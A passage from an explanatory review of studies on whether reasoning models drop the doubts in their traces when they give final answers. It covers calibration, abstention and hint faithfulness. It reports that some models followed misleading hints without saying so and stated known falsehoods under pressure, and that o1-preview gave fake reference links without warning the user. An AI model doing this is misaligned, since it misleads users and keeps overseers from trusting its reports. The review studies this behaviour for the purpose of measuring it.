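Instructions can recover some of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's question, telling it to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Recall rose in both reasoning and ordinary models, with no significant loss of precision. So at least some of the definite answers came from models that could have abstained if told to.

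### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

The results so far don't show whether the missing doubt was ever in the trace. A model may answer a question about a ladder confidently because it never noticed the gap. To find out, Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the same responses with the judge reading both the trace and the answer. Recall went up, so the judge found uncertainty in traces whose answers showed none. Precision went down, especially for s1.1, so the judge also found uncertainty where the model was right to answer.

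An invented example shows why the fall in precision matters. Suppose a model gets 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones:

| What the judge reads | Unanswerable questions with doubt | Answerable questions with doubt | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45 | 3 | 45% | 94% |
| Trace and answer | 75 | 25 | 75% | 75% |

Reading the trace reveals doubt on 30 more unanswerable questions, but also on 22 more answerable ones, where a definite answer was appropriate. If this model habitually writes doubtful phrases on about a fifth of all questions, many of the extra 30 could also be habit, rather than cases where it recognised that a question was unanswerable and left that out of its final answer.

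On answerable questions, the model may have resolved the extra doubt before the trace ended, or the judge may have counted a routine "wait" as doubt, which is quite possible for s1.1. The precision score doesn't distinguish between these cases. Precision fell even though the judge had the correct label.

The comparison therefore suggests that reasoning models express uncertainty in their traces on some unanswerable questions and then respond as though those questions had answers. This happens less often than the amount of uncertainty in the traces would imply.

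### Problems with a missing number

A narrower test removes one piece of information from a problem that was solvable before. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such a problem formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow logically from the premises P. Removing a premise p creates a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without p, Q)| ≠ 1

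Exactly one answer follows from the full set of premises, but this is no longer true if we remove p. For example, if James runs three 60-metre sprints on each of 3 days a week, he runs 540 metres a week. We can't calculate that total without knowing the length of a sprint.

The team built four sets of questions. The first contains 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The second has 300 simple word problems, each ending with the question from a different problem, so a story about cookies may end by asking about pencils. For the third, the team removed a number from each of 582 school-level word problems and checked by hand that the problems had become unsolvable. For the fourth, they removed a necessary premise from each of 58 competition problems.

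GPT-4o then judged whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. This test is stricter than the rule in *AbstentionBench*, where a caveat next to a definite answer could be enough. The table shows the share of responses in the first three sets that met the stricter test.

| Model | Undefined formulas | Mismatched questions | Missing number |
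|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0% | 88.3% | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.3% | 46.9% |
| o3-mini | 76.0% | 93.0% | 23.7% |
| o1 | 78.0% | 99.0% | 55.7% |

The comparison of s1.1 with Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, gave the same result as before, with different questions and a different judge. The rate for s1.1 was 26 to 41 points lower on all three sets. On the competition problems, where noticing the gap takes substantial mathematical work, both models had a rate of 15.4%. OpenAI's o1 was again the exception, with the highest rate in every column of the table. The effect seems to depend on how a developer trains a reasoning model, although o3-mini, also from OpenAI, did much worse than o1 when a number was missing.

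The missing information did lengthen the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and o1. DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 3,246 tokens on the problems with a missing number and 1,226 on the complete versions, while o1's averaged 838 and 348. Qwen2.5 wrote about the same amount either way. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and thousands of tokens, then answered 2. Much of the extra text consisted of rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Fan and colleagues found that the models often identified the missing information early but kept going.

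A user who saw only "2" would learn nothing of this. The time the model took would be a better warning than its answer.

### Hedges in ordinary answers

Abstention benchmarks test whether a model reports doubt when it clearly should. For ordinary factual questions, the simpler measure is how often a model hedges a wrong answer without being asked to. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

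Three of the five models that Sadi and colleagues tested are reasoning models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They ran these at their lowest reasoning setting and ran the other two, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with thinking disabled. Two human raters coded the answers, but nobody scored the reasoning traces.

When the subject was missing from a question, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones, but the wording barely changed. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 guesses (5.7%) named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

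Over both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The share was 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b, 82.5% for Nemotron and 71.3% for Qwen3-Next, compared with 80.9% for Gemma 3 and 60.8% for Gemma 4. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. Hedges appeared more often in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), but they predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

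Three features of the study probably make the answers look more confident than they would in normal use. The system prompt included an instruction to give accurate and concise answers, which discourages caveats. The raters put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category instead of counting them as hedges, so some "unhedged" answers were mildly qualified. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so even the complete versions were nearly impossible to answer.

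In Pandey and colleagues' study of gpt-oss-120b's traces, the ratio between hedges and checks reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.56 for hedges in final answers. The gap would fit a loss of useful information between trace and answer, but the studies used different questions, scoring methods and mixes of models. Traces also have thousands of words to search for hedges, while a short answer may have ten. A proper test would score the traces and answers from the same responses, which Sadi and colleagues did not do.

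### Hints that the answer leaves out

The closest large study comparing reasoning traces with the answers that follow them is about misleading hints rather than doubt. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of hint test as Anthropic on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 multiple-choice questions came with hints that pointed to a wrong option, and some hints were presented as coming from a stolen answer key. Young analyzed the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted option, using a program to search the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

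| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The trace contained hint-related words in 9,222 cases, and the answer also contained them in only 37% of those. Answers rarely mentioned a hint that was absent from the trace. The share of cases where only the trace contained hint-related words varied widely between models. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 93.0% for gpt-oss-120b, but 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

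Much of this variation may come from answer format. In the models with the highest rates, the answer was usually just a letter. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned a hint. An answer of "C" leaves out the hint along with the reasoning, the evidence and any doubt. The reader loses this information, but its absence doesn't show that the model singled out the hint to leave out.

Other cases look more selective. One gpt-oss-120b trace included a plan not to state that a certain option was false, "to avoid confusion". On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a medical reason for option B, but its answer defended the hinted option D with an argument about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. The answer dropped a reservation and also added new support for a conclusion that the model had reached for another reason.

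The keyword search is another limitation. Some of the words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", occur in ordinary reasoning about a question, and a long trace is more likely to contain them. The search could also miss a hint that an answer mentioned in other words. A case could count as influenced even if the model would have given the same answer without the hint, so some of these answers may have been mistakes that happened to match the hint.

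A model can mention a professor's opinion in its trace and trust it completely, so the 55.4%, even if exact, would not be a rate of unreported doubt. Occasionally a model mentions such a source and also doubts it. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and decided to "go with C". Its final answer was only the letter. The study does not count how many of the 5,820 cases contained such a conflict.

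### When the answer follows the plan

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which describes safety tests of a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for programming, appears to show the opposite. The model's final statement agreed with the conclusion of its reasoning in about 98% of the tasks that Meta examined, or about 96% by a more detailed count in the same report. This agreement may suggest that little doubt is lost between the reasoning and the final answer.

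The tasks came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs, for example by instructing it to spread a false claim. The researchers first established what the model believed without pressure and kept 387 tasks on which its belief was consistent. OpenAI's o3 then read each trace and checked whether the response followed the approach the model had announced.

A model can follow the approach it announced in its reasoning and still mislead the reader. Suppose a company's instructions tell a model to promote a tea as a cure for colds. The trace reads, "No tea cures colds, but the instructions ask for this claim, so I'll make it." The answer then promotes the tea. It agrees with the reasoning, but the reader doesn't learn that the claim is false. The Code World Model's statements contradicted its own knowledge in 237 of the 387 tasks, so most of the agreement Meta measured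 was of this kind.

In a more relevant comparison from the same report, the model scored 44.8% for honesty when the judge saw only the final answer and 55.5% when the judge also saw the trace. Meta explains that the trace often reveals what the model knows, or that it is uncertain, even when the answer does not. The difference of about 11 points reflects known falsehoods as well as doubts, and it comes from situations designed to produce dishonesty, so it can't be used as an estimate for ordinary use.

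The two results are consistent if we distinguish decisions from reservations. A model's answer nearly always follows the decision at the end of its trace, but it often leaves out the reservations that came before that decision.

In 2024, OpenAI published an early count of a related problem, deceptive responses from o1-preview. An automated monitor flagged 0.8% of the model's responses, and in 0.38% of all responses the trace contained some evidence that the model knew its answer was incorrect. Most of these 0.38% were responses to requests for articles, websites or books that the model couldn't look up. In one example, a user wanted more references about brownies. In the trace, the model wrote that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should provide "actual or plausible links". The answer listed recipes with fake links and did not warn the user.

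The figure is low partly because its denominator includes every response, and in most of them the model had no reason to invent anything. A response also counts only if there is evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong, whereas a model with unreported doubt may only suspect that its answer could be wrong. The monitor also had to infer this knowledge from sometimes ambiguous wording, such as "plausible", which might have meant "fake but convincing" or "probably right".

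### What rate of unreported doubt can be defended?

The percentages in these studies range from 0.38% to 75.3%, largely because the studies count different things. Even with perfect labels, the figure would vary widely depending on which group is counted. Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces, of which 300 contain doubt. It resolves the doubt in 200 of them and leaves it unresolved in 100. The final answers mention 40 of the unresolved doubts and none of the resolved ones.

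| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that omit a standing doubt, out of all answers | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
| Standing doubts that the answer omits | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Doubtful traces followed by an answer without doubt | 260 / 300 | 87% |

The 6% would matter most to someone deciding how far to trust the model's answers in general. The 60% measures how well the model reports the doubt it still has. The 87% is the easiest to calculate, because it only requires searching for doubtful words, but it includes 200 cases in which the model correctly left out a doubt it had settled.

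None of the five studies sorts doubts into resolved and unresolved, so none can supply the 6% or the 60%. Unanswerable questions come closest to isolating unresolved doubts, because sound reasoning can't answer them. But a model can dismiss a justified doubt for a bad reason. For example, s1.1 might decide that the ladder must be 5 metres long because textbook ladders usually are. The error is then in the reasoning, and an answer that faithfully reported the end of the trace would contain no caveat.

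*AbstentionBench* allows a rough upper limit on how often its two open reasoning models doubt that a question can be answered but leave that doubt out of the final answer. On unanswerable questions, the distilled R1 model gave an answer without any recognised sign of doubt 54% of the time, and s1.1 did so 57% of the time. Apart from errors by the judge, unreported doubt can't be more common than that. The true share is lower, because some of those traces contained no doubt and others settled it with an invented detail. The printed examples show that the share is above zero, but not how large it is.

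These limits apply to two models from early 2025 and to questions that researchers chose for having no definite answer. The tests of newer models, such as Qwen3.5-27B and Nemotron 3 Super, measured hints or hedges instead. The evidence doesn't support any particular rate for the questions people ordinarily ask. To find one, people would have to read a sample of complete traces, mark each doubt that was still unresolved at the end, and check whether the answer mentioned it.

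## Can reasoning models state their confidence accurately when asked?

Final answers often leave out doubt, but a user can ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100%. Reasoning models usually answer this more accurately than comparable models without reasoning training, but on hard questions they still claim far more certainty than their accuracy supports. Studies from 2025 tend to stress one finding or the other, so they can seem to contradict each other.

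### From a percentage to a score

Researchers usually put the request in the same prompt as the question, and the model writes its confidence after its answer. They can then score the numbers with the calibration error and AUROC described earlier. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions and get 50 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 45 points |
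| B | 95% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 25 points |
| B | 65% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 35 points |

Model A has a calibration error of 45 points. Model B's is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 35, or 30 points. B also has the better AUROC, 0.70 against 0.50, because it tends to give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A third measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 95% confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.95², or about 0.90, and a right one adds almost nothing. Lower scores are better, and B has 0.30 against A's 0.45.

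B does better than A on every measure but is still overconfident by 30 points. It will therefore look improved in a study that compares it with A, and badly overconfident in a study that tests it alone.

### Better than its counterpart

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with 32 billion parameters to non-reasoning counterparts from the same four model families. They prompted each model to solve the question, assess its confidence in the answer, and pick one of the ten ranges described earlier. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence into those models' reasoning traces to start the assessment.

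The reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons (six models on six sets of 1,000 questions). The table shows one pair, with the value for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct first and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B second.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.8% → 72.7% | 12.9 → 4.2 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA (general knowledge) | 51.7% → 49.1% | 29.7 → 19.5 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
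| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 48.5% → 59.2% | 23.0 → 11.5 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | 33.3% → 40.1% | 43.1 → 24.5 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.9% → 78.5% | 9.4 → 10.5 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 56.0% → 64.6% | 23.0 → 3.9 | 0.636 → 0.654 |

The models were about equally accurate on the two general-knowledge sets, so higher accuracy can't explain the better calibration there. In the fourth row, the calibration error fell by almost half, but an AUROC of 0.537 is barely better than guessing. The distilled model stated lower confidence overall, but its confidence was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also rarely stated a confidence below 55% on TriviaQA, though Qwen2.5 was worse, choosing one of the top two confidence ranges for more than 80% of its answers.

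The count of 33 should be 32, because the calibration error in the fifth row went up, making it a fourth exception. The count also relies on main results for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, two different models, that are identical to three decimal places on all six sets, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. The main finding still holds, because the other four reasoning models show the same general pattern.

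### What the trace contributes

Yoon and colleagues also cut traces off at every tenth of their length and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level at each point. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the trace went on, while that of their non-reasoning counterparts did not. Making the models continue by appending "Wait," did not reliably improve calibration further.

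To find out which parts of the trace mattered, the researchers removed some of them and had the distilled R1 model state its confidence again. GPT-4.1 did the rewriting for two of the versions. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Version of the trace | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 6.3 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 10.9 | 0.837 |
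| Without alternatives and backtracking | 16.1 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 15.0 | 0.689 |

Without the hedges, the model stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time. It had become overconfident, but its answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% generally wrong. The hedges therefore affected how high its stated confidence was, but the model didn't need them to separate right answers from wrong ones.

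Removing the alternatives did more damage. In one original trace, the model is asked which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant, and it considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before settling on Denmark. The pruned version only links the order to Denmark. The result shows that the model's stated confidence depends on the alternatives in the text, but deleting the case against an answer would make almost any reader more confident in it.

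Models without reasoning training also became better calibrated by writing this kind of text. When GLM-4-32B was given three of the distilled model's traces as examples, its calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 points to 2.9.

### Overconfident when wrong

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) but did not compare them with ordinary models. They asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 on five sets of questions. The models often gave more than 85% even when they were wrong, and four different wordings of the request made little difference.

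Calibration was worst where accuracy was lowest. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best of the four models. A model that always gave its confidence as 95% would have a correlation of −1 if its accuracy never exceeded 95%, because its calibration error would be 95% minus its accuracy. Gemini's confidence therefore seems to have changed very little with the difficulty of the questions.

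Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning had mixed effects on calibration, although they conclude that it makes models more overconfident. They varied the amount of reasoning only for Claude and o3-mini. More reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average across all the questions. On the science questions in GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by more.

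Deeper reasoning did the clearest harm on questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. The calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Since all the answers are wrong, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its wrong answers. Its calibration can still improve overall, because this selection leaves out every question that deeper reasoning fixed.

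The same change in a model's confidence can also look like a large improvement or a serious decline, depending on the measure. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and gives 70% confidence to all of them. After more reasoning, it gives 95% to the right answers and 75% to the wrong ones. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to a perfect 1, and the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28. But the calibration error doubles from 20 points to 40, because the wrong answers now form a separate group with 75% confidence and 0% accuracy.

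### A conflict over factual questions

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models at different stages of training. Skywork-OR1-32B is the distilled R1 model after further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 is not a direct continuation of DeepSeek-V3, so that comparison is looser. The table gives calibration errors in points.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
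|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 75.2 | 24.0 | 18.3 | 57.0 | 13.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.1 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 35.4 | 8.2 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 62.3 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 51.5 | 32.4 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 43.8 | 48.3 | 44.2 | 35.6 | 29.9 |

The mathematics and science results agree with those of Yoon and colleagues, but the factual results do not. The distilled R1 model was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5 on both sets of factual questions, whereas Yoon and colleagues had found it better calibrated on two other sets.

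Differences in question difficulty may explain part of the conflict. The distilled model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of the SimpleQA questions it was scored on, and a habit of stating high confidence makes calibration much worse when most answers are wrong.

The form of the request probably matters too. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage instead of a labelled range. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a probability without labels, the distilled model's advantage in calibration almost disappeared. Its calibration error was 18.4 points on TriviaQA, compared with 19.5 for Qwen2.5, and 38.0 on NonambigQA, compared with 37.4. Its confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers better on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.806 compared with 0.735. The finding that reasoning models are better calibrated therefore depends partly on offering them labels such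 as "likely" and "almost certain".

The two models' calibration scores also cover different questions, because each score leaves out the questions that the model declined to answer. Qwen2.5 declined 2,492 of the factual questions and the distilled model only 76. On the questions that only the distilled model attempted, it was right 3.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 71.7 points, which implies an average stated confidence of about 75%. These questions don't explain the whole difference in calibration, because the distilled model also had a larger error on the questions that both models answered (64.0 points, compared with 59.1 for Qwen2.5).

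These refusals matter more to users than the calibration scores do. Qwen2.5 responded that it didn't know, while the distilled model gave answers that were nearly always wrong, with a stated confidence of about 75%.

All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or early 2025. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that the problem with factual questions is smaller in larger models. Zeng and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and more often declined to answer them.

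### Reading confidence from the trace

If the alternatives in a trace determine the stated confidence, another model should be able to estimate that confidence by reading the trace. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with 270 questions and DeepSeek R1-32B, a shorter name for the same distilled model.

Podolak and Verma began with the default arrangement, in which the model gives its answer and then its confidence without reasoning at length first. The model was regularly overconfident. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, was more reliable than the model's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma suspected that the stated confidence was inaccurate because the model had not explored other possible answers before giving it.

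They therefore forced the model to reason for a set number of tokens before answering. Its stated confidence then predicted its errors much better, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

Finally, they gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which used each trace to estimate how likely each answer in a list of candidates was. For a question about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, it might estimate 80% for Cleisthenes, 15% for Solon and 5% for Pericles. If the first model had answered "Cleisthenes", the second model's confidence in that answer would be 80%.

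With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.851 and the reader's had 0.841. The trace alone therefore predicted errors almost as well as the model's stated confidence. If the model had not been asked for its confidence, its final answer alone would have left this information out.

In the default arrangement, by contrast, the model had not written out the alternatives, so it could not have reported them in its answer. An answer can lack a warning because the model never explored the alternatives, or because it explored them and didn't mention them. Asking for a confidence score helps with the second problem, but the first also requires more reasoning.

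Podolak and Verma suggest that stated confidence may be little more than a summary of the alternatives in the trace, but their results only partly support this. The correlation between the model's confidence scores and the reader's was 0.57, so the scores often differed on individual questions even though they predicted errors about equally well. The reader also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers added the correct answer to its list of candidates. If a trace never mentioned Cleisthenes, the presence of his name on the list could have lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence in a wrong answer.

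### A fresh critical reading

Mei and colleagues tested whether a model could improve its estimate by criticising its own trace. They call this introspective uncertainty quantification. A new session of the same model receives the trace and estimates the chance that the original answer is right, without changing the answer. The researchers tried three prompts:

- a neutral one, which included the original confidence and asked the model to reason about its uncertainty;
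- a critical one, which also included the original confidence but asked for flaws in the reasoning;
- a stricter one, which asked for flaws and left out the original confidence.

Mei and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. The correct year is 1969, but the model guesses 1961 from Serra's age and early career and states 75% confidence. The second session's output criticizes the reasoning for relying on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowers the confidence to 20%.

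On average, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse and the two critical prompts improved it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini benefited, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. The researchers left out Gemini because it did not sufficiently support analysis of its traces.

These gains don't prove that the second session found the mistakes. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and always states 85% confidence. Subtracting 30 points from its confidence in every answer cuts the calibration error from 45 points to 15 without identifying any wrong answers. Prompting a model to look for flaws could have the same effect if it lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. This would also explain why the strictest prompt slightly worsened calibration on StrategyQA, an easier set where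 there was less overconfidence to remove.

Zeng and colleagues got the opposite result for DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA. They asked the model to evaluate its confidence in a second turn of the same conversation, and its calibration error rose from 32.4 points to 55.1. The two procedures differ in whether the model starts afresh and whether it is told to look for flaws, and neither study tested those differences separately.

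Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured whether a second reading of the reasoning trace helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1, all open-weight models from 2025. The table compares the AUROC of simply asking for confidence with that of three ways of judging the full trace afterwards.

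| Method | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Second reading, no special instruction | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Second reading, checking the logic | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Second reading, attending to hedges | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

A second reading made little difference, and telling the judge to look for hedges and signs of certainty gave the worst result in every subject. SELFDOUBT made useful predictions from hedges, but it weighed them against checks. A judge that focuses on hesitant wording may penalise doubts that the trace later resolved.

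### Asking the same question twice

Repeated sampling adds information that a single trace may lack. Del and colleagues had each model answer the same question several times and state its confidence each time. They took the most common answer and combined two numbers:

score = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × average stated confidence

Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and average confidence is calculated over only those samples. Suppose two samples both answer 1969, with 90% and 80% confidence. Agreement is 1, average confidence is 0.85, and the score is the mean of the two, about 0.93. On another question, one sample answers 1961 with 90% confidence and the other answers 1969 with 70%. The program breaks the tie at random. If it picks 1961, agreement is 0.5 and the score is 0.70. Ranking by stated confidence alone would have put this answer, at 0.90, above the one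 both samples gave to the first question, at 0.85.

The next table gives AUROC averages over the three models and 17 tasks.

| Method | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
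| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Podolak and Verma's experiment suggests that a long trace may already consider several answers, but a second attempt evidently still helps. Agreement is weak with two samples partly because they either agree or they don't, so it can't rank one agreed answer above another. Adding stated confidence breaks those ties.

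Some results differ from the averages. AIME makes up a third of the mathematics average, though it has only 60 questions and its results are very uncertain. On the 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the AUROC rose from 0.787 with a single stated confidence to 0.855 with the combined score from two samples, a smaller increase than the average gain. In law, stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers poorly even with eight samples (0.594), and agreement between only two samples did better (0.614).

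Del and colleagues measured only how well the scores rank answers, so a combined score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance of being right. Sampling also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If both samples had answered 1961 with 90% confidence, the wrong answer would have scored 0.95.

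## Why is the final answer more confident than the reasoning?

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can reveal doubt that its answer omitted, so the model sometimes still had that doubt when it wrote the answer. Four explanations could account for why an answer omits doubt. The model may have resolved the doubt in its reasoning trace, in which case a confident answer is appropriate. Training may reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The trace may point so strongly to one conclusion that the model treats it as nearly certain. Or developers may have trained the model to write its answers in a more assured style than its traces.

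### The doubt was resolved

The leap-year run in which the model did the division is an example of resolved doubt. If this explanation is right, the model's confidence should actually be higher by the end of the trace, and any doubt that reasoning can't settle should still appear in the answer.

Scalena and colleagues found strong support for the rise in confidence. In the traces they analysed, confidence after the commitment boundary always stayed above the midpoint between its level without a trace and its level after the full trace. Two gpt-oss-20b traces for the same MATH-500 problem also typically shared most of the answers that the model considered and dropped, with a median overlap of 0.71. The model seems to weigh and discard particular candidates rather than random ones, as we would expect if it were resolving a doubt.

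However, the analysis covered only traces that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. It would exclude a trace in which that confidence rose from 0.10 to 0.45 and the model was still undecided between two options. The study therefore describes reasoning that worked and can't show how often doubt remains at the end.

Unanswerable questions are the main problem for this explanation. s1.1 could not have found the length of the missing ladder by checking its work, yet it gave a speed without a caveat. Resolution probably explains many confident answers to ordinary mathematics problems, where a recheck can settle most doubts, but it can't explain s1.1's answer here.

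### A guess scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

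expected score of "I don't know" = 0

If wrong answers lose no points, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even for a stranger's birthday, where the chance is about 1/365. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both can answer 60 correctly but can only guess at random on the other 40. A model that guesses can expect 70 points, while one that answers "I don't know" gets 60. The guessing model ranks higher, although it can be expected to give 30 wrong answers and the other gives none.

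A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer:

expected score of guessing = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The paper gives it as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds. With 60% confidence, a model would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With 90% confidence, it would average 0.6 points and should answer. In the 100-question test, the guesser would now score −20 and the other model would still score 60.

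Most tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but they suspect it may also score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

The rewards used in reinforcement learning can have the same effect more directly. In the earlier training example with 4 right outputs out of 16, an "I don't know" in the correct format would have received the same advantage as a wrong answer, about −0.6. If all 16 outputs had been wrong, they would have had equal rewards and each would have received an advantage of zero. The pressure to guess therefore comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right, and it can explain confident answers to impossible questions only if the habit of guessing carries over to them.

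If the reward is the cause, changing it should change the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows models can be trained to abstain by rewarding it, but not that ordinary rewards removed abstention in the first place. In Tülu 3, as described earlier, reinforcement learning lowered abstention by only one or two points.

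The argument is also much better at explaining why a model doesn't say "I don't know" than why it leaves out a caveat, because it concerns whether the model answers, not how it words the answer. A program that extracts the number gives the same score to "19" and "19, assuming 2028 is a leap year". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hedges, omitted details and questions to the user are other ways to signal uncertainty, and that their paper covers only the top-level decision about what to say.

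### The trace has already settled on a conclusion

If a reasoning trace ends with "so the length is 3 inches", the model can easily predict the token "3" in its answer, whether or not that length is correct. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They tested it on vision-language models, which take both images and text.

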